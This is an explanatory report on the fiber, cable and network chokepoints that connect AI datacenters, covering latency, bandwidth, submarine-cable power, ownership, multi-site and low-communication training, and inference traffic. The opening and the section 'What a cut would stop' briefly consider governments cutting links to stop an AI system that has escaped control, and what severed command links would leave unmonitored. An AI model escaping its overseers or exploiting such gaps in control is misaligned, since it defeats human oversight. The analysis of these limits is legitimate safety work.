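# Chokepoints in the Physical Network Linking AI Datacenters

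## How AI datacenters are connected

An AI datacenter is a building or group of buildings full of chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, and the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of them. Fiber-optic cables connect the chips to one another, sites to other sites, and sites to users and maintenance engineers. Many cables share the same trench, building or beach. Such a place is a chokepoint if many users depend on it, an outsider could control or damage it, and it has few alternatives.

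A ship's anchor, a saboteur or a hostile government might disrupt the links at a chokepoint and interrupt AI services that companies and states rely on. A government or developer might also try to use the same chokepoints to interrupt an AI system that has escaped its control. Whether a disruption would interrupt the AI in either case depends on what the links carry and how far apart their ends are.

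Distance puts a floor under delay. Light in glass fiber needs about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each kilometer, a figure given in NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories*, and no equipment shortens it. Engineers call this travel time latency. They call the amount of data a link can carry per second its bandwidth, here in terabits per second (Tbps), or trillions of bits. Moving outward from a single chip, latency grows about a millionfold while the bandwidth available to each chip shrinks:

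| Stage | Typical distance | One-way latency | Order of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack | under 2 m | about 10 nanoseconds | tens of Tbps per chip |
| Inside a building | up to 2 km | up to 10 microseconds | 1 to 2 Tbps per chip |
| Across a campus | up to 10 km | up to 50 microseconds | the same or less |
| Between sites over land | tens to thousands of km | 0.1 to 20 milliseconds | tens of Tbps per fiber pair |
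| Exchange building to landing station | tens to hundreds of km | 0.1 to 2 milliseconds | tens of Tbps per fiber pair |
| Across the Atlantic | about 6,600 km | 33 milliseconds | over 200 Tbps per cable |

### From the rack to the campus

A rack is a cabinet of servers. The current top model from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, links 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that they behave almost like a single machine. Each GPU can exchange 24 Tbps (3 terabytes per second) with the others, but only 3.6 Tbps with everything outside the rack. Designers make the links inside the rack faster because chips that share one model constantly exchange partial results and can do little until these arrive. For this reason, *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, treats high bandwidth and low, predictable latency as a joint requirement. Copper wires still carry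 most of this traffic. At today's speeds they reach well under 2 m, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), which strongly limits how many chips can be linked this closely.

Links longer than a few meters carry data as light through optical fiber. A transceiver, a plug-sized device at each end of the fiber, converts electrical signals to light and back. Manufacturers sell different models for different distances. *ACOS* (2026), a paper on optical switches, lists prices of $650 for 100 m, $850 for 500 m and $1,100 for 2 km. Operators still keep the cables short. Microsoft built a two-story datacenter near Atlanta so that it could place racks above one another and shorten the cables between them, according to *Infinite scale*, the company's account of its new AI sites.

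Links inside a building fail often, so designers plan for failures. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, NVIDIA presented a network for up to 512,000 GPUs in which each GPU's 1.6 Tbps connection splits into eight smaller ones, each leading to a different switch. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that, by NVIDIA's figures, this network detects a fault within 3 milliseconds and keeps 90% of its bandwidth, while a conventional layout lost all of it for about a second. Spare paths inside a building require some extra fiber and switch ports, but a spare path between two cities requires a second trench.

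Google has extended the same kind of network beyond a single building. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a design in which a whole campus works as one computer. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, the network can connect 134,000 of Google's own chips in one datacenter and, with additional software, combine more than a million across several datacenters into a single training cluster.

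### How light carries the data

In every fiber link, terminal equipment at one end encodes data onto a laser beam, which travels down a glass strand about as thick as a hair to a detector at the other end. Inside a datacenter, the equipment mostly varies the brightness of the light, which is cheap and quick. Over long distances, it also varies the phase, the position of the light wave in its cycle, and sends light in two polarizations at once. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane*, call this coherent transport and note that its receivers need an extra laser and much more signal processing.

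One fiber carries many beams of light at once, each with a slightly different color, or wavelength. An industry engineer quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *What is a submarine cable* puts each wavelength at hundreds of gigabits (billions of bits) per second, so a few dozen of them give one fiber tens of terabits per second. Traffic in each direction normally has its own fiber, and the two make a fiber pair, the unit in which companies buy and sell long-distance capacity. New ocean cables typically hold 16 to 24 pairs, according to *The Economics of Submarine Cables* by TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks the world's cables.

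Glass fiber absorbs a little of the light it carries. The best fiber loses about 0.16 decibels per kilometer, according to *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* (2018). At that rate, only about a sixth of the light is left after 50 km, and none would be detectable after an ocean crossing. Operators therefore place an amplifier every 50 to 100 km. The usual kind is a length of fiber containing traces of the element erbium. A small laser inside the amplifier supplies energy to the erbium atoms, and the passing signal triggers them to release it as more light of the signal's own color. This strengthens all the wavelengths together without converting them to electricity, but the laser needs power.

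### Over land and under the sea

Long-haul fiber, the buried or overhead cable that runs hundreds of kilometers across a country, is easy to power because its amplifiers sit in huts along the route and draw on the local grid. Microsoft uses it to connect its Atlanta site to a sister site in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km away in a straight line, so a signal takes at least 5 milliseconds each way. The company built a separate long-distance network for AI traffic and reports adding more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year.

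Traffic for the outside world usually leaves the company's network in an exchange building, often in the middle of a large city, where dozens of telecom and cloud companies rent space and connect their equipment with short cables. Data bound for another continent then travels to a landing station, the coastal facility where an ocean cable meets the land network. For most of its length, the ocean cable is as wide as a garden hose and lies directly on the seabed; near the shore, crews add steel armor and bury it. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* counts more than 600 active and planned submarine cables in 2026. It lists the capacity of MAREA, which runs between Virginia and Spain, as 224 Tbps; the links inside a single NVIDIA rack can move several times that much.

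An undersea cable has to carry power for its own amplifiers because there is no grid to connect them to in mid-ocean. *Solar storms and submarine internet cables* (Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues, 2022), a study by Google engineers of whether solar storms could disable cables, describes how this works. Power equipment in the two landing stations sends a constant current of about 1 ampere through a copper conductor around the fibers, and the current returns through the earth. One Atlantic cable in the study is 6,600 km long and has a resistance of 1.3 ohms per kilometer. The two stations together supply about 10,450 volts. At 1 ampere, the conductor uses about 8,600 of those volts, which leaves less than a fifth for the amplifiers.

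Normally the landing station at each end of a submarine cable provides half the voltage. If one station's equipment fails or loses power, the other can raise its output to power the whole cable. The cable's insulation limits the voltage to between 12,000 and 15,000 volts. *Importance of Amplifier Physics in Maximizing the Capacity of Submarine Links* (2018) points out that on cables longer than about 5,000 km, the power that reaches the amplifiers limits how much data each fiber can carry.

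### Who owns the links

A message from an AI datacenter to a user abroad may cross infrastructure owned by four or five companies. Telecom carriers own much of the fiber on land. They also used to own nearly all undersea fiber, through consortia in which every carrier that wanted capacity took a share. In the late 1990s, entrepreneurs built private cables and sold capacity on them. Both models survive, but large cloud and content companies now lead. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have publicly known investments in more than 60 cables, up from 20 in 2017 (Mauldin 2026, *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*). TeleGeography compares the usual arrangement to a condominium in which a cloud company is the main tenant and sells its spare fiber pairs to others or swaps them. Four firms, from the United States, France, Japan and China, supply the great majority of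 undersea cables.

Mauldin (2026) reports in *Connecting the AI Revolution* that cloud companies, content companies and AI developers used 75% of the world's international capacity in 2025. That figure includes video, social media and ordinary cloud storage, and Mauldin says nobody can separate out the AI share. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing from the cloud companies, are building private networks between their most important datacenters. Governments can put pressure on a network through its owner, since every owner is subject to some state's law.

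### Four kinds of traffic

What an interruption does depends on which data it stops.

The heaviest traffic comes from training, which produces a model by adjusting the numbers that make it up, called weights. Groups of chips work on different portions of the data and must then combine their results. Huang and colleagues stress that every chip has to finish its exchange before any can go on, so one slow link can leave thousands of chips idle. In *synchronous* training across several sites, this holds for the long-haul links too. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study, finds that fiber delay over tens to hundreds of kilometers can be enough to lower the share of time in which the chips do useful work. A broken link stops the run, which wastes time and money, but the model is seldom lost because operators regularly save copies from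 which they can resume.

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, sends much less data over long distances than training does. A typed question and its answer amount to a few kilobytes. As Xu and colleagues point out, separate copies of a model can handle separate requests without communicating, so an operator with copies at several sites can redirect users from a disconnected site to another one. Users still notice an interruption at once, though, and lose any half-written answer. Some operators also divide a single request among many machines, and NVIDIA says this form of inference, like training, needs a steady and predictable network.

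Copies of weights and data are large but usually not urgent. Kimi K3, one of the largest models whose size is public, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which a single 800-gigabit-per-second connection could move in about a minute. Training datasets can be far larger. If the link drops, the transfer resumes later where it left off, and a delay of hours does little harm unless someone is waiting for the copy.

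Operators' commands to start a job, check its progress or shut down a server use almost no bandwidth. Companies often keep them physically separate from high-bandwidth traffic. Google Cloud, for example, uses one network to connect its AI chips and another for storage and general access. If the commands are cut off, the chips can keep running their last job, but engineers can no longer monitor or stop it remotely. This matters if the link was cut to stop an AI system.

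### What makes a link a chokepoint

*Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) defines a chokepoint as a point in a network on which the target depends heavily, over which an outsider has influence or control, and for which substitutes are limited. A link has to meet all three tests. For physical cables, the second test should include exposure to damage, since a fishing boat can cut a cable without otherwise controlling it.

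The two submarine cables connecting Taiwan to its outlying Matsu Islands were a chokepoint because the islanders depended on them, the cables lay exposed on the seabed, and the backup, a microwave radio link, could carry too little data to replace them. Both cables broke in February 2023. Bandura, Murphy and Bryja report in *Risk Beneath the Waves* that text messages then took hours to arrive, if they arrived at all, and banks struggled to process payments on time.

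MAREA is as exposed as any other cable and carries a great deal of data. If it failed, the companies that use it would still have other routes, because they follow what TeleGeography calls a "safety in numbers" approach and spread their traffic over several cables. Those cables may also have spare capacity, since owners tend to install transmission equipment gradually as demand grows. When Porcellacchia and colleagues removed cables one at a time from a model of the world's network, they found the loss of any single one "close to costless". This result applies to the network as a whole, but not to some poorly connected places; they cite a single break near Alexandria in 2013 that cut internet speeds in Egypt by 60%. The result also does not cover several cables in one corridor failing together.

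Satellites do not change the assessment of either link much. Starlink, the largest satellite network, had an estimated total capacity of about 350 Tbps when it had some 7,000 satellites. That is roughly one and a half times the capacity of the MAREA cable alone, and users all over the world share it. Starlink could have kept the banks on Matsu running, but it could not replace the Atlantic cables.

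Whether a cable is a chokepoint can depend on who is using it. Suppose two datacenters share one synchronous training run and a single buried route connects them directly. If a digger cuts it, e-mail and most chatbot requests take another route and arrive a few milliseconds late. The training run needs a detour with enough free bandwidth, and every extra kilometer adds delay each time the datacenters exchange data. Unless the operator has arranged such a detour in advance, the route is a chokepoint for the training run but for few other users.

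## What a training run spread over several sites needs from its links

The size of the model and how often the sites exchange results determine how much bandwidth two datacenters need to share a training run, and how long they can go without it.

### Sharing one step between sites

A model trains in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight so that the model would have predicted that text better. The simplest way to divide a step between sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same total, so all copies are identical when the next step begins.

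Developers can also divide the model by splitting single calculations between chips or by giving each group of chips a few of the model's layers. These chips exchange partial results many times within a step, so they have to be close together. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta kept the split calculations inside one zone of a building, let the layers span zones, and used only data parallelism between buildings. About 11% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

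Data parallelism tolerates distance because chips can send the gradient for one layer while they are still calculating the next. Part of the exchange then overlaps with useful work. Without any overlap, the whole exchange lengthens the step:

> exchange time = propagation time + (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth

Parameters are the model's weights, and propagation time is the 5 microseconds per kilometer that light takes to travel through fiber. The formula assumes that each link carries the whole gradient about once in each direction. Sites can do this by forming a ring, in which each site cuts its gradient into pieces and passes them to its neighbors, which add their own numbers and pass them on. Once a piece contains every site's contribution, the total continues around the ring until all sites have it.

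### A run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* applies this formula to a run far larger than any so far. The research group started from the difficulty of finding 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a datacenter beside each plant and a 4,800 km fiber ring joining the sites. Together they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days.

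The run would need about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allowed the exchange to add at most 5%, or roughly a quarter of a second. Each number in the gradient takes 16 bits, so the whole gradient comes to about 1,150 terabits. At 6 petabits per second (6 Pbps, or 6,000 Tbps), the exchange takes:

- propagation: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds = 24 milliseconds
- transmission: 1,150 terabits ÷ 6,000 Tbps = about 190 milliseconds
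- total: about 220 milliseconds, or 4.5% of the step

Distance accounts for about a ninth of the total. Doubling the length of the ring would add 24 milliseconds, while halving its bandwidth would add 190. Delay matters more in runs with shorter steps and in runs that divide the model's layers between sites. Li and colleagues found that dividing the layers can be the faster arrangement for models built from many specialized parts, whose gradients are very large.

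Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, made up of $290 million for digging and fiber and $120 million for switches. The estimate does not include transceivers. At 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) per wavelength, 6 Pbps takes 7,500 wavelengths, each with a transceiver at both ends. The whole ring would need about 345,000 transceivers. Even at $1,000 each, roughly the price of a model that reaches 2 km, they would nearly double the cost of the network, and long-distance models cost more. The network would still be a small part of the project's cost. Epoch AI estimates $90 billion for the datacenters and $150 billion for the racks of chips, so even a network costing ten times its estimate would add less than 2%.

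A single ocean cable is too slow for the same exchange. Epoch AI gives the capacity of the MAREA cable as 200 Tbps. At that rate the gradient takes about 5.8 seconds to cross, longer than the step itself. If the transfer overlapped perfectly with computation, each step would stretch from 4.8 to 5.8 seconds and the run would occupy the entire cable. Without any overlap, each step would take more than twice as long as it does now. Meeting the quarter-second target would take about 27 cables of that size.

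One cut turns the ring into a line, but every site can still reach every other because traffic for the broken link can go the other way around. If routers redirect that traffic, each surviving link carries twice as much, and the exchange grows from 220 to a little over 400 milliseconds, about 9% of the step. Software that switches to an exchange pattern designed for a line could avoid most of the increase. A second cut elsewhere splits the sites into two groups that cannot combine their gradients, and the synchronous run stops. Epoch AI's price covers one trench per route, so a single digger could sever all 120 fiber pairs between two neighboring sites.

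### Runs that already cross long distances

The clearest published measurement comes from NVIDIA, which trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, first in one Chicago datacenter and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run reached more than 96% of the single-site speed. The chips at each site first combined their gradients locally, then the sites exchanged the combined results, and each site distributed the total to its own chips. NVIDIA also cut the long-distance transfer into chunks and sent them while the chips were calculating.

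A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to Ashburn and back. A straight fiber would take about 10, so the actual route was probably much longer than the straight-line distance. The test shows that a synchronous run can handle a delay of this size without slowing down, but the test used only about a hundredth as many GPUs as the largest sites now hold. Larger clusters finish each step sooner, so they have less time to exchange data while computing.

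Microsoft built its dedicated network between Wisconsin and Atlanta for such runs, and the Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, some of the fiber is new, and the rest is fiber the company bought years ago and repurposed. Microsoft spread the work over distant sites because it could not find enough land and power in one place.

*Multicluster training*, a page of notes on such runs, quotes a Microsoft executive who put the capacity of this network at up to 400 Tbps in 2025. By the formula, a link of that capacity would carry the gradient of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model like Kimi K3 in about 0.1 seconds, and that of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model in almost 3 seconds. Microsoft says it designed the network for models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters", which would need more bandwidth, more compression or longer steps.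 Microsoft does not report in either of its two accounts how much speed a run loses when it spans both sites.

Real networks may also cost much more than Epoch AI's estimate. Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its datacenters (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). Those deals may cover much more than one training network.

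Other developers have disclosed less. According to *Multicluster training*, Google trained its first Gemini model synchronously across several sites, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Neither company has said how far apart the sites were, but the distances may have been short. Epoch AI believes that Google split the training of a later model, Gemini 2.5, between neighboring buildings, and Meta's buildings were at most tens of kilometers apart.

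A long link can delay a training run even when it is intact. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, simulated two sites separated by 5 milliseconds of delay. A 250-megabyte transfer from the distant site arrived while the local chips were exchanging 4 gigabytes through the same switch. The switch ran out of memory and dropped about 91% of the incoming data. The sender could not react until notice of the loss had crossed the link, so the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. Because the sites wait for the slowest transfer, one such delay holds up every chip. In the same simulations, holding the data briefly at the destination instead of dropping it shortened whole training steps by up to about 5%.

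So a training run may not be able to use all the spare bandwidth on a detour. A general-purpose network with 10 Tbps free may deliver less than that if other traffic arrives in bursts.

### Exchanging results less often

Low-communication training cuts the traffic by letting each site work alone for many steps. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, usually written H, on its own data. It then sends the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it reached. The sites average these differences and treat the average as one large gradient:

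> shared update = average over all sites of (starting weights − weights after H steps)

This divides the traffic by H. In the original version, however, every site still waited for the slowest one.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divide the chips into independent groups, called learners, and the model into 24 fragments. After each step, a learner reports its progress to a central program, the synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer handles one fragment per step, so it covers the whole model every 24 steps. Once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported, it collects their versions of the fragment and leaves out any learner that has not reported. It then updates the shared version, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends it back.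 The learners keep training throughout and swap in the new fragment when it arrives.

In most of the experiments the quorum was a single learner, and the synchronizer then waited up to one more step for others. In a test with eight learners on chips of different speeds, requiring all eight kept the chips busy only 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no extra wait, the chips were always busy, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the short wait raised the score to 37.0 and still kept the chips always busy.

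The authors then modeled much larger systems in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, some chip fails roughly every 26 seconds. The table gives the modeled *goodput*, the share of chip time that goes into useful steps:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronous group, no resizing | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
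| One synchronous group that resizes around failed chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

More learners help because a failure interrupts only the learner where it happens. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a summary for Google DeepMind's website, compares 88% for the new method with 27% for conventional training. The 27% is for a synchronous run that cannot resize itself. Google trained its own recent models with resizing, so the 58% for conventional training with resizing is the fairer comparison. The model covers failing chips, not broken fiber. A cut link would affect the synchronizer in much the same way, since the learner would stop reporting, but the chips behind the cut would still be working.

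The summary also says that the method needs 0.84 Gbps between datacenters, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training. Both numbers are in the paper and come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight datacenters, with 1-second steps and chips that spend 95% of their time calculating. The 0.84 Gbps figure also depends on the learners compressing each number to 4 bits; at 16 bits, the method needs 3.3 Gbps.

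The exchange formula explains the roughly 236-fold gap. Sending one fragment of 24 per step divides the traffic by 24, and compression divides it by another 4. The remaining factor of about 2.5 arises because a fragment can take almost two steps to arrive, while the conventional gradient has to cross in about 0.7 seconds. That 0.7 seconds is available only if most of the conventional exchange overlaps with calculation. Without overlap, the exchange would need far more than 198 Gbps.

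A small real run supports the simulation. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread over four regions of the United States, on links of 2 to 5 Gbps, and training ran about as fast as it did inside one datacenter. Conventional training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a conventional run would reserve more bandwidth.

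The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model. If each site works alone for 50 steps and then sends 5 bits per parameter, one update is 360 terabits. At 4.8 seconds per step, the sites have 240 seconds to send it, so each needs about 1.5 Tbps in each direction, which two 800 Gbps wavelengths can carry. A synchronous run that spread its exchange evenly over each step would need 240 Tbps.

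Rejoining after an outage takes more bandwidth. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner that has been away too long must copy data about three times the size of the model from a healthy learner within H steps. At 16 bits per number, that is about 3,460 terabits in 240 seconds, or 14 Tbps. An operator who bought only the 1.5 Tbps needed for routine updates could not bring a site back in time.

It is uncertain whether the method works at this size, because the sites' copies of the model diverge when they train separately. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier tests of DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued to 23 sites, the factor would be about 1.8, and a 100-day run would take 180 days. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no consistent loss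 of quality with eight learners, but their largest model in that comparison had 9 billion parameters, 8,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's.

Large developers have a reason to avoid the risk, because a 1% loss of useful computing on a $240 billion cluster wastes $2.4 billion, several times what Epoch AI estimates the fiber network to prevent it would cost. Li and colleagues write that Meta considers only methods that leave the results of training unchanged, since approximations would make it harder for its researchers to improve and debug the model. As of December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models overall.

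### How long a link can be down

When a link fails and another route exists, the first delay is the time the routers take to detect the failure. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ScaleAcross*, using an emulation of two small datacenters with a round trip of 22 milliseconds between them. They made one route silently drop all its traffic. With the standard settings of BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell one another which routes are available, the routers waited 180 seconds for a message before they switched routes. With an added protocol that checks the route every 10 milliseconds and treats it as failed after three missed checks, traffic resumed after about 110 milliseconds.

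In Epoch AI's example, the run would lose about 37 steps with the slow setting and a small part of one step with the fast one. The emulation had a spare route ready and moved under 1 Gbps, so it measures only how fast routers react, not whether a detour could carry hundreds of terabits per second. It also tested a failure that is hard to detect. When a digger cuts a fiber, the equipment at the ends can detect the loss of light directly.

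If no other route exists, the outage lasts until someone repairs the cable. Telecom companies design long-distance links to work 99.999% of the time, which allows 86 seconds of downtime in a 100-day run. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, tested how much of that reliability low-communication training needs by simulating four sites that each trained alone for 50 steps and then sent an update through an imperfect link to a hub. When each site missed 2% of the exchanges at random, the model's final error rose by 0.8%, which could be due to chance. Missing 10% raised it by 2.4% when the outages were short and 3.8% when they were long. Missing 21 to 25% raised it by 6.7% with short outages and 15.9% with long ones.

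Reddy concludes that a link can be down for 2% of the exchanges, or two days in 100. This is weak evidence for large models because the test model had 22,000 parameters. A single run with a 70-million-parameter language model was consistent with this, losing 0.8% with 5% of exchanges missed and about 2% with 20% missed, but it covered only the start of training. Its long outages lasted about eight exchanges, which would be half an hour in the 72-trillion-parameter example, so the result does not cover a link that stays broken for a week.

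Corrupted data did more harm than missing data. Reddy's compressed format stores one scale for every 32 values, and a wrong scale distorts all 32. In the language model, one wrong bit per million in these scales was enough to ruin the run. A receiver therefore has to check each block of data and discard any that fails. This is safe because the run can tolerate a few missing updates.

### What a cut would stop

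A cut would halt a synchronous run if it separated the sites completely or left too little bandwidth to be worth using. The operator can then restart from a saved copy on the sites that are still connected, without the missing chips. Losing one of Epoch AI's 23 sites removes about 4% of the computing power on average. When two equal sites share a run, losing the link between them halves the speed, but each site can continue alone. This limits what anyone could achieve by cutting links to stop a run.

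If a detour exists but has too little bandwidth, the run slows. If an operator can find only 100 Tbps for the 72-trillion-parameter model, each exchange takes about 11.5 seconds, and the run proceeds at less than half speed even if the exchange overlaps perfectly with computation. For a 340-billion-parameter model like the one in NVIDIA's test, each exchange over the same detour would take under 0.1 seconds, and the delay would probably go unnoticed.

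A brief outage would barely affect a low-communication training run. In INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet, each participant trained alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. A half-hour outage that fell entirely between exchanges would not have slowed the run. In a longer outage, the run would lose the disconnected site's contribution while the other sites continued. If the outage cut off the synchronizer, every site could keep training, but their copies of the model would drift apart until the link returned.

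Much of today's training is also easier to spread out than the runs described so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a training program adjusts its weights according to which attempts succeeded. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and Epoch AI notes that the model generating them can be two to five updates old. The sites that generate attempts receive new weights from time to time and send back text. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training over the internet, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with attempts from more than 800 machines. Losing the links to some of them would have reduced the number of attempts without stopping the run.

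The largest synchronous runs stay on dedicated land fiber because only land routes offer enough capacity at a reasonable price. Once a trench is open, laying 120 fiber pairs is as easy as laying 20, and Epoch AI estimates that each extra pair costs only $57 per kilometer. New ocean cables have only 16 to 24 pairs because their power supply is limited. Low-communication training would not face this limit. Each site in the 72-trillion-parameter run would need 1.5 Tbps, less than 1% of the MAREA cable's capacity, so a developer willing to accept the uncertain loss of quality could already train one model on both sides of the Atlantic.

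## What AI services need from cross-border links

Answering users' questions takes far less bandwidth than training a model, but a broken link can affect many more people. The chips that answer a chatbot user are often in another country, and a cable fault can force traffic onto a longer route, reduce capacity or cut the connection. Users may also lose the service while the model is still reachable, if the fault cuts off more distant systems that check logins or manage the servers.

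### How a request reaches a distant model

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the device first looks up the service's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. It then opens a connection to that address, which takes one round trip, and agrees on encryption keys, which usually takes another. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports that these two steps took a median of 63 and 108 milliseconds in tests of commercial AI services over good and bad simulated connections.

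The service checks the user's account, and a program called a load balancer picks a datacenter that has free chips and a copy of the model. The chips process the whole question, then generate the answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about four characters in English. Most chatbots stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as it is ready.

The load balancer may pick a datacenter on another continent. *HACO* (2026), a paper on running AI agents reliably, describes how Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out access to models, can keep requests within one part of the world or spread them over its whole network. Customers can look up afterwards where a request went. Cloudflare, which runs models on chips across its worldwide network, does not specify where a request will run. A company that builds a product on such a service may not know which cables the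 product depends on.

Cloud companies also offer their strongest models in fewer places than weaker ones. They group their datacenters into regions, each covering one area. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) found Claude Opus 4.1 in only three of Bedrock's regions, while the smaller Claude Haiku was much more widespread. If a country loses its route to those three regions, the nearest substitute may be a weaker model.

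### When the route gets longer

Network delay is only part of the wait for an answer. *SkyWalker* (2025), which describes a load balancer for models in several regions, reports that sending a request to another region typically adds up to 200 milliseconds before the first word appears. A small model on a modest chip can take about 300 milliseconds to process a 512-token question.

Queues at a datacenter can delay a request more than distance does. Martin and Dogar timed more than 900,000 very short requests between Amazon's regions, in August 2025 and again in January 2026. Nearby datacenters usually answered first, but for the slowest 5% of requests, users in three busy regions would have waited less if they had sent them to another continent. Connection times stayed steady, so the most likely cause is a shortage of free chips in the busy regions.

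Cable faults add delays of a similar size. Cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025 led Microsoft to warn its cloud customers (Gambrell (2025), *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East*). *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News* (Hicks) found that traffic between Amazon's cloud and Europe took 100 to 200 milliseconds longer after the cuts but lost almost no data, while some traffic near the break did lose data. Kentik (2025), a company that measures internet traffic, saw delays at every cloud provider it tracks. Many cloud routes also became about 40 milliseconds slower when engineers took a single cable between Europe and Asia, SMW-5, out of service for planned maintenance, according to Kentik's *Cloud Observer*. Microsoft's routes slowed mainly on working days, perhaps because the company moved some traffic to a longer path when demand was high.

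Suppose a detour adds 150 milliseconds to each round trip. A new chat takes about three round trips before the first word arrives: one to connect, one to set up encryption and one for the question, so the answer starts about 450 milliseconds late. After that, the words arrive as fast as before because the server sends them without waiting for a reply to each one.

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools such as web search, incurs this delay repeatedly. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) records a coding agent that made 24 requests over 15 minutes in response to one human instruction. With the same detour, the agent would finish 3.6 seconds late if it kept one connection open and 10.8 seconds late if it opened a new one for each request. The longer delay is about 1% of the task's duration. Delay can take up a larger share of shorter tasks. Bouazizi's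 data include a personal assistant agent that took 11.4 seconds per task on a normal connection and 24.4 seconds over a simulated satellite link with a 680-millisecond round trip. The difference equals about 19 round trips, but this is a rough figure because the same tasks took between 5 and 31 seconds without any added delay.

### How much bandwidth is enough

A million tokens a second is a large service. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, faster than most people read, it can answer 20,000 people at the same moment. As raw text this takes very little bandwidth:

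> 1,000,000 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 32 Mbps

The plain text of a million tokens a second takes 32 megabits (million bits) per second, which a good home connection carries easily. Streaming it takes about a hundred times as much bandwidth, because the service wraps each small piece of text in labels and formatting. Bouazizi reports 398 to 440 bytes per output token, which brings a million tokens a second to between 3.2 and 3.5 Gbps. That is still under half a percent of the capacity of one 800 Gbps wavelength.

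A calculation based on conversations gives a similar result. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) reports that a question and its answer together average 7,593 bytes across several open models. If people in one country had a billion such exchanges a day, the traffic would average 0.7 Gbps. Answers have probably grown longer since, and peak traffic is higher than the average.

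Other uses are heavier. Image generators in Bouazizi's data sent back about 13,000 times as much data as they received. Video analysis works the other way, with uploads of about 1.3 megabytes per request and short written answers. The personal assistant agent sent 176 kilobytes per task and received 354, partly because agents send the accumulated conversation and tool descriptions to the model again at each step. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) reports that agents upload more than they download, so the balance seems to vary with the task and with which traffic the researchers count. The table shows what could pass through a link of 10 Gbps, an eightieth of one modern wavelength:

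| Use | Data in the busier direction | Number per second at 10 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| 500-token answer, raw text | 2 kilobytes | 625,000 |
| The same answer, streamed | about 210 kilobytes | about 6,000 |
| One task by the personal assistant agent | 354 kilobytes | about 3,500 |
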